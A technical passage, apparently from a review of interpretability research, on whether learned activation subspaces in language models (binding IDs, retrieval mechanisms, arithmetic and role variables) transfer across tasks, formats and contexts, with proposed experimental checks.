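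The same difference affects the lending example. At the end of "The borrower is", a subspace may carry the requested role. The prompt "Omar signs the" names a person instead, so there is no requested role to swap. A subspace learned at the first prompt could fail on the second even if the model represents the roles well. A swap meant to test whether the model reasons from the role should change who the borrower is, at a token in the story that both prompts share.

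Information at the end of a question can still be quite general. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama-70B picks items from a list. An attention head's query vector determines which earlier tokens the head attends to. The team took query vectors from a prompt asking for a fruit and inserted them into a prompt asking for a vehicle from a different list. For requests of this kind, the model chose the item in the new list that fitted the original request 86% of the time.

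The heads found with object categories also worked for professions (84%), but less well for nationalities (50%) and barely for rhymes (4%). The vectors also worked across list formats and languages, and to some extent across tasks. They worked poorly when the question came before the list, because the model could mark each matching item as it read. A subspace learned on "Maya lent Omar a drill. Who is the borrower?" might likewise fail when the question comes first.

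### Binding IDs across tasks

Earlier evidence of transfer between tasks comes from binding IDs, vectors that tie an entity to its attributes. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used contexts that place, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city one of them lives in. They propose that the model marks the two members of each pair with matching IDs. The vectors at the k-th name e and the k-th country a are then

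f(e) + b(k) and g(a) + c(k),

where f and g represent the words, and b(k) and c(k) are the IDs. The model answers by finding the country whose ID matches the name's.

The researchers estimated the differences between IDs by averaging activations over 500 contexts, then used these differences to swap the two names' IDs. Accuracy in a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters fell from at least 99% to at most 1%, as expected if the model now matched each person with the other's country. Swapping the countries' IDs as well restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had no such effect.

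To test transfer, they removed the ID differences from contexts with three people, which reduced accuracy to about chance. They then added differences estimated on another task. The last column of the table rescales accuracy as (X − F) / (T − F), where F is the floor, measured with random vectors.

| Task that supplied the IDs | Example | Accuracy on capitals | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | "Alice lives in the capital city of France." | 0.88 | 1.00 |
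| Parallel lists | "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively." | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Food | "Alice likes eating the apple." | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Shapes | "The square is green." | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Biographies | A name followed by a description of the person's work | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| None (random vectors) | | 0.31 | 0.00 |

The IDs transferred well between tasks with quite different content. Feng and Steinhardt expected biographies to be harder, because each description is about a sentence long and has no single token that corresponds to a country's name. The table covers only transfer from the other tasks to capitals.

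A binding ID doesn't necessarily represent a role. All these tasks match the first entity with the first attribute, so the transferred vectors could encode order, like the ordering IDs in the belief stories. Feng and Steinhardt found that changing the apparent positions of the tokens hardly affected the answers. This rules out a simple code for a token's position, but the model could still assign the IDs by counting pairs. In a text about two loans, a binding ID might mark which loan a person took part in. Maya and Omar took part in the same loan, so they would share an ID, and the model would need something else to mark who lent to whom.

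Exchanging binding IDs changed the model's answers to questions that required a further inference. Feng and Steinhardt told a 65-billion-parameter model where two people live, for example that Elizabeth lives in the capital of France. They then added statements such as "The person living in Paris likes tan" and asked what colour Elizabeth likes. The model answered correctly 73% of the time for the first person and 79% for the second. After they exchanged the IDs of either the names or the countries, accuracy fell to 24–28%. The score compares only the two people's answers, so a complete exchange should reduce accuracy to the model's usual error rates of 27% and 21%. The measured accuracy was close to these rates, so the answers changed almost as often as they could.

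This result differs from Qwen's with the sorting rule, perhaps because of how the vectors were obtained. Feng and Steinhardt averaged activations instead of training their vectors to change an answer, so the vectors were not fitted to one question. They also changed the link between person and country, which both the city and the favourite colour depend on. But the models and tasks differed too, so this comparison does not establish the cause.

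Binding IDs did not explain how a model answered one multiple-choice task. Each prompt listed two labelled options, such as "A: Negative" and "C: Positive", before the review to be classified. Feng and Steinhardt swapped the activations at the end of each option between two prompts with the letters reversed, and this almost completely reversed the letters the model chose. The option text and its place in the list were the same in both prompts, so swapping binding IDs would have changed nothing. They conclude that the activations combine the letter and the option directly. A new answer format can therefore change how a model links two things, and changing a subspace learned in the old format may then have no effect.

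### Mixed retrieval in longer contexts

Most of the evidence for order pointers comes from texts with two or three entities. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 pairs or triples and found that models combine three ways of finding an answer. They separated these with prompts such as the following:

- The base is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
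- The source is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

Swapping the last token's vector from the source into the base gives a different answer for each mechanism.

| Mechanism | What the vector carries | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | jam |
| Lexical | The pair that contains Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | pie |
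| None of these | Nothing that changes the answer | tea |

The reflexive mechanism helps the model answer questions such as "Who loves tea?". The model reads "Tim" before "tea", so the vector at "Tim" cannot record what Tim loves. The vector at "tea" can instead hold a pointer back to "Tim", which the model later uses to find the answer.

A pointer to "pie" and the answer "pie" produce the same result in the table. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used source answers that were absent from the base, such as "cod". Swapping at the layer they were studying did not produce "cod", but swapping one layer later, after the model had retrieved the word, did. The earlier layer therefore carried a pointer.

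With 20 groups, the positional mechanism worked well at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many of the other answers were close to the predicted position. The researchers modelled the score of the entity in group i as

score(i) = w · N(i; p, σ²) + u (if i = l) + v (if i = r),

where p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. N is a bell curve centred on p, with a width σ that depends on p. The weights u and v also depend on the groups selected.

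Suppose the bell curve contributes 3.0 to group 6 and 2.8 to group 7, and the lexical mechanism adds 1.0 to group 7. Group 7 then has the higher total, 3.8 to 3.0, although position alone would have selected group 6. In Gemma-2-2B, predictions from the full formula had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. An exact positional pointer scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from assigning every group the same probability. The mixture of mechanisms appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

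*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also found that the positional mechanism in Gemma-2-2B was reliable at the edges of a list but much less reliable in the middle. The mix of mechanisms can also depend on training. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), models trained only on text relied mainly on position, while models also trained on images mainly matched content, even when tested only on text.

An order subspace that works perfectly in a story about two people may therefore fail in a longer one, even if the topic and wording stay the same. Length matters even when the number of entities doesn't change. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences, such as "this is a known fact", between the groups. The results stayed similar at first, but the lexical mechanism weakened as they added more filler. With 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information had almost disappeared for the first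 half of the list, except for the first group. A transfer test for longer contexts should therefore vary the number of people and the amount of filler separately, and report results for each position in the list.

The choice of names also affects which mechanism a swap can reveal. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source so that the lexical or reflexive pointer referred to an entity absent from the base, the model fell back on the noisy positional signal. The same can happen in transfer tests that use different names in the source and the base. If the source is about Carl and Dora and the base about Maya and Omar, a pointer to Carl or Dora has no match in the base, which can make the model look more dependent on order than it is. Using the same names in both, but in different roles and positions, would allow all three mechanisms to work. The base would need at least four people, so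 that the three mechanisms lead to three different answers, all different from the original.

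## What do failed and successful transfers show?

A subspace learned on "lent" sentences may fail on "borrowed" ones because it never represented the role, but it can also fail when the model has a role variable. The table lists the main causes and a check for each.

| Possible cause of failure | Check |
|---|---|
| The subspace encodes a shortcut, such as order of mention | Use pairs for which the role and the shortcut predict different answers |
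| The model represents the role in both conditions, but in rotated coordinates | Fit a rotation on some items and test it on others |
| The test condition uses a different layer or token | Swap the whole vector at each layer and token in the test condition |
| The rank is too low | Retrain at higher ranks in both conditions |
| The model cannot do the test task | Measure its accuracy without any swap |
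| The subspace overfits its training pairs | Test it on held-out pairs, and compare its effect with that of a whole-vector swap |

A low transfer score means little if the model cannot do the task in the test condition, or if even a subspace found in that condition does not work there, so both should be checked first.

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, DAS could not control the carried digit, so the study then replaced whole vectors at layer 27 for the eight tokens before the relevant column. This never produced the predicted answer on 64 new pairs. Too low a rank cannot explain this failure, because replacing a whole vector leaves no direction out. Other possible causes include that the intervention was in the wrong location, that the computation is spread over many places, and that the model does not use a carry in the assumed way.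 The results do not distinguish between these causes.

Closely related variables can have their effects at different layers. When Juan and colleagues extended their study of arithmetic to multiplication, they looked at two intermediate results, which for 47 × 6 are 7 × 6 = 42 and 4 × 6 + 4 = 28. Swapping the first had its clearest effect near layer 36, while swapping the second had a weaker effect over a longer stretch of later layers. A subspace learned for the first result at layer 36 gradually lost its alignment with the subspaces at later layers.

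Too low a rank can reduce the effect by more than the number of missing directions suggests, because some directions work only in combination. In one experiment, researchers split a 22-dimensional arithmetic subspace in half. One half recovered about 23% of the full effect and the other about 7%.

Overfitting may not show up on held-out pairs from the same template. *Whose Effect Is It?* uses a whole-vector swap as a reference, which provides a further check. Swapping along a learned direction can have a larger effect than swapping the whole vector, because the usual DAS training rewards directions that push the answer further. In a two-dimensional example, the input changes an activation by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Swapping the whole vector changes the output by 1. Swapping along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) adds (0.85, 0.35) and changes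 the output by 1.21, partly through a coordinate that the input never affects. When a small Qwen model judged a film review, swapping along a DAS direction at one word moved the answer 8.5 times as far as swapping the whole vector.

This kind of excess depends on how the output responds in the training condition, so it may not carry over to another condition. A subspace could then lose part of its effect on "borrowed" sentences even if it captured the role equally well in both templates. Such a loss would be detectable by dividing each effect by the whole-vector effect in the same condition.

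### Numbers in text and in images

The main experiment by Juan and colleagues is the fullest investigation of an incomplete transfer. Gemma4-12B-it could compute 52 from 17 + 35 or from 91 − 39, with either expression presented as text or as an image. The researchers trained a 22-dimensional DAS subspace for each of the four conditions at layer 43 of 48. Swapping a subspace within the condition it was trained on made the model write the source's complete answer in 69–86% of cases.

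They then reused each subspace in the other conditions. On their scale, 0% is the effect of a random subspace and 100% is the effect of the test condition's own subspace.

- When only the operation changed, reuse recovered 77.3% of the effect on average.
- When only the format changed, it recovered 53.2%.
- Over all eight pairs with different formats, including those where the operation changed too, it recovered 45.5%, with a range from 23.4% to 69.2%.

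The model had solved the same expressions in both formats, and each condition's own subspace worked at the chosen layer and token, which rules out some causes of failure. Transfer between formats was stronger from images to text, where subspaces recovered 57.7% of the effect, than from text to images, where they recovered 33.4%.

### Rotating one subspace onto another

To test whether text and images arrange numbers in the same way along different directions, the researchers tried to convert the changes made by swaps in one condition into the matching changes in another. Call the training condition A and the test condition B. For a matched pair of expressions, the difference between source and base, measured along each condition's own subspace, is

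d_A = R_Aᵀ(s_A − b_A) and d_B = R_Bᵀ(s_B − b_B).

They looked for the rotation Q and the positive number α that minimise the sum, over the training pairs, of

‖d_B − αQd_A‖², where QᵀQ = I.

The constraint on Q preserves lengths and angles, though it also allows mirror images. The factor α stretches or shrinks every difference equally. For new expressions, they then altered the base in the test condition:

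b_B′ = b_B + αR_BQd_A.

Suppose that changing 31 to 52 moves the coordinates by (2, 0) in text and (0, 1.4) in images, and that changing 31 to 40 moves them by (0, 1) in text and (−0.7, 0) in images. A quarter turn scaled by α = 0.7 fits both. If the two movements were perpendicular in text but parallel in images, no rotation would fit.

The table shows how much of the effect each method recovered when the operation stayed the same.

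| Transfer | Direct reuse | Rotation | Rotation and scale | Any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, text to image | 30.3% | 53.1% | 79.1% | 88.9% |
| Subtraction, text to image | 53.4% | 81.1% | 98.3% | 99.3% |
| Addition, image to text | 59.9% | 70.4% | 95.0% | 100.1% |
| Subtraction, image to text | 69.2% | 82.8% | 93.2% | 97.0% |
| Average | 53.2% | 71.8% | 91.4% | 96.3% |

Random rotations recovered almost nothing, with or without the scale factor, and the scale factor without a rotation recovered only 0.6%. This last result does not by itself show that text and images use different directions, because even two identical subspaces could need a rotation to match their coordinates. The axes inside a DAS subspace are arbitrary, since turning them within the subspace leaves the swap unchanged. The evidence that the directions partly differ comes from direct reuse.

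The match also involved most of the subspace. When the researchers kept only the best-matched directions, they needed 16 to 19 of the 22 to reach 95% of the full map's recovery, although the geometric agreement levelled off with fewer directions.

The scale factors help explain the uneven transfer. They were about 0.65 from text to images and 1.28 from images to text. If the two maps were exact inverses, the product of these factors would be 1, but it is about 0.83. A least-squares fit shrinks its predictions when the match is imperfect, so both factors are somewhat too small. After correction for this shrinkage, a change of number moves the activation about 0.7 times as far in images as in text.

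A difference in the size of the normal change can produce one-way transfer even if two subspaces overlap equally in both directions. Suppose a reused subspace captures 80% of the normal change, and the model switches its answer when the captured change exceeds 0.6. If the normal change is 1 in text and 0.7 in images, the captured changes are 0.8 and 0.56, so the swap works only in text. Juan and colleagues think this difference may contribute to the asymmetry, but they have not established the cause. The uneven transfer between sentence constructions could have a similar explanation, so it doesn't necessarily mean that one construction's representation contains the other's.

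### Does a fitted map show a shared subspace?

The 53.2% and the 91.4% come from different tests. In direct reuse, the experimenter takes only the directions from the training condition. With the fitted map, the experimenter takes the change of number from the training condition but inserts it along directions trained in the test condition. The map is fitted on examples from both conditions. High recovery with the fitted map is therefore evidence that the two conditions share a geometry, but not that they share a subspace.

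A rotation can map directions between models that have no activation space in common, so its success there cannot mean that the models share a subspace. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fitted rotations between language models from different families, using directions that make a model more likely to produce a particular word. It fitted each rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. The test compared side effects on other words. For example, pushing a model toward "dog" should also favour "puppy" over "carburetor". In the middle layers, the side effects of a rotated direction had a correlation of 0.78 with those of the receiving model's own direction.

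A role variable with only two values, such as lender and borrower, produces differences along a single line. A rotation and a scale factor can map any line onto any other, so fitting such a map would succeed even between unrelated variables, such as role and grammatical number. The test becomes informative with several roles. For English and German, an experimenter could fit the map on lenders, borrowers, sellers and buyers, then test it on teachers and pupils.

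Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, ran such a test on a variable with many values, the concept that fits a description. They gave Llama-3.1 70B examples of descriptions followed by words, then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", for which the answer is "moon". Each set of examples counted as a different context. They looked for a subspace that kept its structure across the middle and late layers, without training it to change the output.

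They then fitted an orthogonal map between two contexts on some concepts and tested it on others. They took the difference between two concepts in one context, rotated it with the map and added it in the other context. At layer 44, this shifted the log odds toward the intended word by about 17, which was close to the effect of a swap within one context and far above that of a random subspace. They did not compare this with an unrotated transfer, so the result does not show how much the rotation helped. The contexts' subspaces also overlapped more as the number of examples grew, which would leave less for a rotation to correct.

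In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared transfer with and without a rotation on calendar reasoning. They used prompts in which the time from January to March equals the time from May to an unnamed month. They separated the activation into parts that depend on single months, on pairs of months and on all three. One part encoded the gap between the first two months in the middle layers, and another encoded the answer in later layers.

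The researchers replaced these parts with the corresponding ones from a version about hours. The part for the gap usually worked without adjustment, though in the Llama models it transferred better from hours to months than from months to hours. The part for the answer transferred inconsistently at first but much better after they rotated it, so its poor direct transfer was partly due to different coordinates.

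### How can researchers keep a map from overfitting?

A flexible map fitted to enough data from both conditions could learn the task instead of revealing a shared geometry. Testing on items left out of the fit guards against this, but how well depends on which items are left out. Arora, Liu and colleagues held out 30% of the combinations of names, nouns and dates in their prompts. Every combination of months still appeared in the fit, so their test shows that the map works when the wording changes but doesn't show whether it works for new months.

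The 91.4% in the arithmetic study comes from held-out expressions, but other expressions with the same results could have appeared in the fit. In a stricter test, Juan and colleagues excluded 20 of the 100 results from the fit altogether. The map then located the right number among those 20 in 75.5% of cases, compared with 38.3% for random subspaces and 5% by chance. But this test measured the positions of the numbers in part of each subspace, not the model's answers, and DAS had learned the subspaces from all 100 results.

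Another safeguard is to restrict the map. In 22 dimensions, a rotation and a scale factor have 232 free parameters, while an arbitrary linear map has 484. A match found with a completely unrestricted map is not evidence, since such a map can match any network to any algorithm, as Sutter and colleagues proved under mild conditions. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) compared maps between models that relate images to text. A rotation learned on pictures of pets also made the models' text vectors more similar for a different dataset, while less restricted linear and non-linear maps transferred poorly to text. In the arithmetic study, lifting the restriction raised recovery only from 91.4% to 96.3%, so most of the match did not depend on the extra freedom.

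Composing maps is a third safeguard. The arithmetic team combined a map for the change of format with a map for the change of operation to get from addition in text to subtraction in images. Over four such transfers, the combined maps recovered 79.9% of the effect, compared with 80.7% for maps fitted directly. Maps that each fit by accident would be unlikely to combine so well. However, the second map in each chain had been fitted on data from the final condition, so even this test does not cover a condition absent from the fitting data.

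The team came closer to that by predicting the positions of numbers in one condition from the other three. They assumed that changing the format and changing the operation each add a fixed kind of shift. For results excluded from the fit, the predictions matched the right number among 20 in 58.9% of cases, compared with 3.8% when the team shuffled the numbers. They still needed data from the fourth condition to compare its real positions with the predicted ones, and they did not insert the predicted activations into the model.

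### When success comes from shared output words

Successful transfer can also have more than one explanation. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* treats it as evidence against overfitting, because a direction overfitted to one context would not be expected to work in others. This reasoning holds for features that differ between the contexts, but not for features they share. In the arithmetic study, all four conditions require the model to write digits, so a subspace that encoded only "write a 5 next" would work in all of them.

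Juan and colleagues tested this by examining how the model chooses a digit. The output layer has a vector for each token, and a token's score depends on how far the final activation extends along that vector. Only differences between scores affect which digit the model chooses, so the ten digit vectors define nine relevant dimensions. The researchers rotated the axes of each 22-dimensional subspace so that nine directions contained all of its overlap with those dimensions. The other 13 had no overlap, so they could not directly affect the choice of digit.

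The results support the objection for the digit about to appear. Removing the digit dimensions from the swap cut its success from 70–87% to less than 1%, while removing nine random dimensions left it at 34–79%. The subspace for addition in text also had some effect on the prompt "Repeat this number: 7 =", which requires no calculation.

The 13 hidden directions affected the next digit instead. The researchers started from an expression such as 17 + 14 = 31 and took the two parts of the swap from sources whose answers had the same first digit, such as 52 and 57.

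| Nine output directions from | 13 hidden directions from | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 52 | 52 in 79.9% of cases |
| 52 | 57 | 57 in 69.2%, 52 in 3.7% |
| 52 | An unrelated number | 57 in 8.9% |

The probability of the first digit was about 96% whether the hidden directions came from 52 or 57. In a separate test, the researchers supplied the shared first digit and let the model continue without further changes. The hidden directions redirected the next digit in 77.6% of cases. Attention at the next step carried the information forward, and later layers converted it into a form the output layer could use.

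Juan and colleagues conclude that the hidden directions store the complete number until the model uses it, but their intervention supports a narrower claim. When the two sources were 52 and 67, the most common answer was 57, which has the first digit of 52 and the second digit of 67. A store that held only the next digit would produce the same result. The geometry suggests that the store holds more. If it held only the final digit, it could identify about 45% of a random set of 20 held-out numbers, well below the 75.5% they found. But they have not shown that the model uses this extra information. The same geometry appeared when the model merely repeated a number, so it may come from preparing a multi-digit answer rather than from arithmetic.

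The result was weaker in a second model, Ministral-3-14B. Swapping the hidden directions made the intended second digit the model's top prediction in 38.9% of cases, compared with 5.3% without the mismatch. This replication did not include the comparison between direct reuse and rotation, so the 53.2% and 91.4% figures come from only one model.

The objection applies less to the calendar study, at least for the gap between two months. The replacement for that part came from prompts about hours, whose answers are numbers, but the model still gave the right month, so that part's transfer cannot depend on shared answer words.

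### An equivalent check for role names

If the answer is a person's name, using different people in the source and base rules out copying the answer word as an explanation for a successful transfer. Using different people doesn't rule this out when the answer is the name of a role. For example, suppose Maya lent Omar a drill and the prompt ends with "Omar is the". A direction that only raises the probability of "lender" relative to "borrower" would work in active and passive sentences, and with either "lent" or "borrowed", without representing who lent the drill.

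An experimenter could adapt the digit test as follows:

1. Train a subspace of at least two dimensions at the end of "Omar is the", and separate the direction that overlaps with the difference between the output vectors for "lender" and "borrower". If a word has several tokens, use the first token on which the two words differ.
2. Add to the story that borrowers sign the red form and lenders sign the blue form.
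3. Take a source in which the person is a lender, and swap only the hidden directions.
4. Supply the continuation "person who must sign the" and see which colour the model chooses.

If the hidden directions carry a role that the model later uses, the answer should change from "red" to "blue". The experimenter would also run two controls, one swapping only the output direction and the other swapping in hidden directions from a source in which the person is also a borrower. Neither control should change the colour.

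A positive result would be stronger evidence of an abstract variable than the digit experiment provides, because nothing in particular would lead the model to prepare a colour at "Omar is the". A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the model could recompute the role from the unaltered story at later tokens.

### What each result supports

The table assumes that the model can do both tasks, that each condition's own subspace works and that random subspaces do not.

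| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The subspace transfers unchanged | The conditions share directions that affect the answer | The shared variable may be order of mention or an output word. Cross-condition swaps and the hidden-direction test can separate these from the role |
| It transfers only after a rotation | The conditions arrange several values in the same way, but along different directions | There may be no shared subspace. For a role with two values, the fit is no evidence of a common variable |
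| It transfers one way only | The directions that affect the answer overlap in part | One condition may use additional directions, or its activations may change less for the same difference in role |
| It does not transfer at all | This subspace is not a general role variable at the tested layer and token | The model may represent the role along other directions or in another place, or the subspace may have overfitted its training pairs |
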